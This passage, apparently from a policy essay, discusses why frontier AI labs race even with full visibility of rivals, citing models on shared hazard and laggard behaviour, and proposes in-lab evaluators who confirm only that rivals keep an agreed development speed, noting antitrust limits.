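Labs would still have reasons to race even if they could see each other's systems perfectly. In one example from the same paper, two firms that split the market evenly whatever they do would both stop at a technology level of about 1.0. If market share depends on who is ahead, they reach between 1.9 and 3.5, even though each sees the other's every move. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes part of this extra speed to the fact that labs share the danger. With N labs, each counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds, whether or not it can see its rivals' systems. The threshold that the benefit of slowing must exceed is therefore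 at least N times as high for a single lab as for the industry acting together.

Disclosure can show rivals which results are achievable, and it shows a laggard how far behind it is. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is moderately hostile to the leader waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, but a highly hostile one may use it sooner.

These objections apply mainly to detailed disclosure. The firms in the lag model need to know only whether a rival is still keeping to the agreed speed. An evaluator inside each lab could tell the others this without revealing methods, test scores or the size of anyone's lead, so two close rivals would not find out how close they were. The labs would have to agree on a speed and a way to measure it, and the law may not let competitors do that by themselves. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation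 or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, but a joint limit on how fast companies improve their products goes well beyond working on safety.
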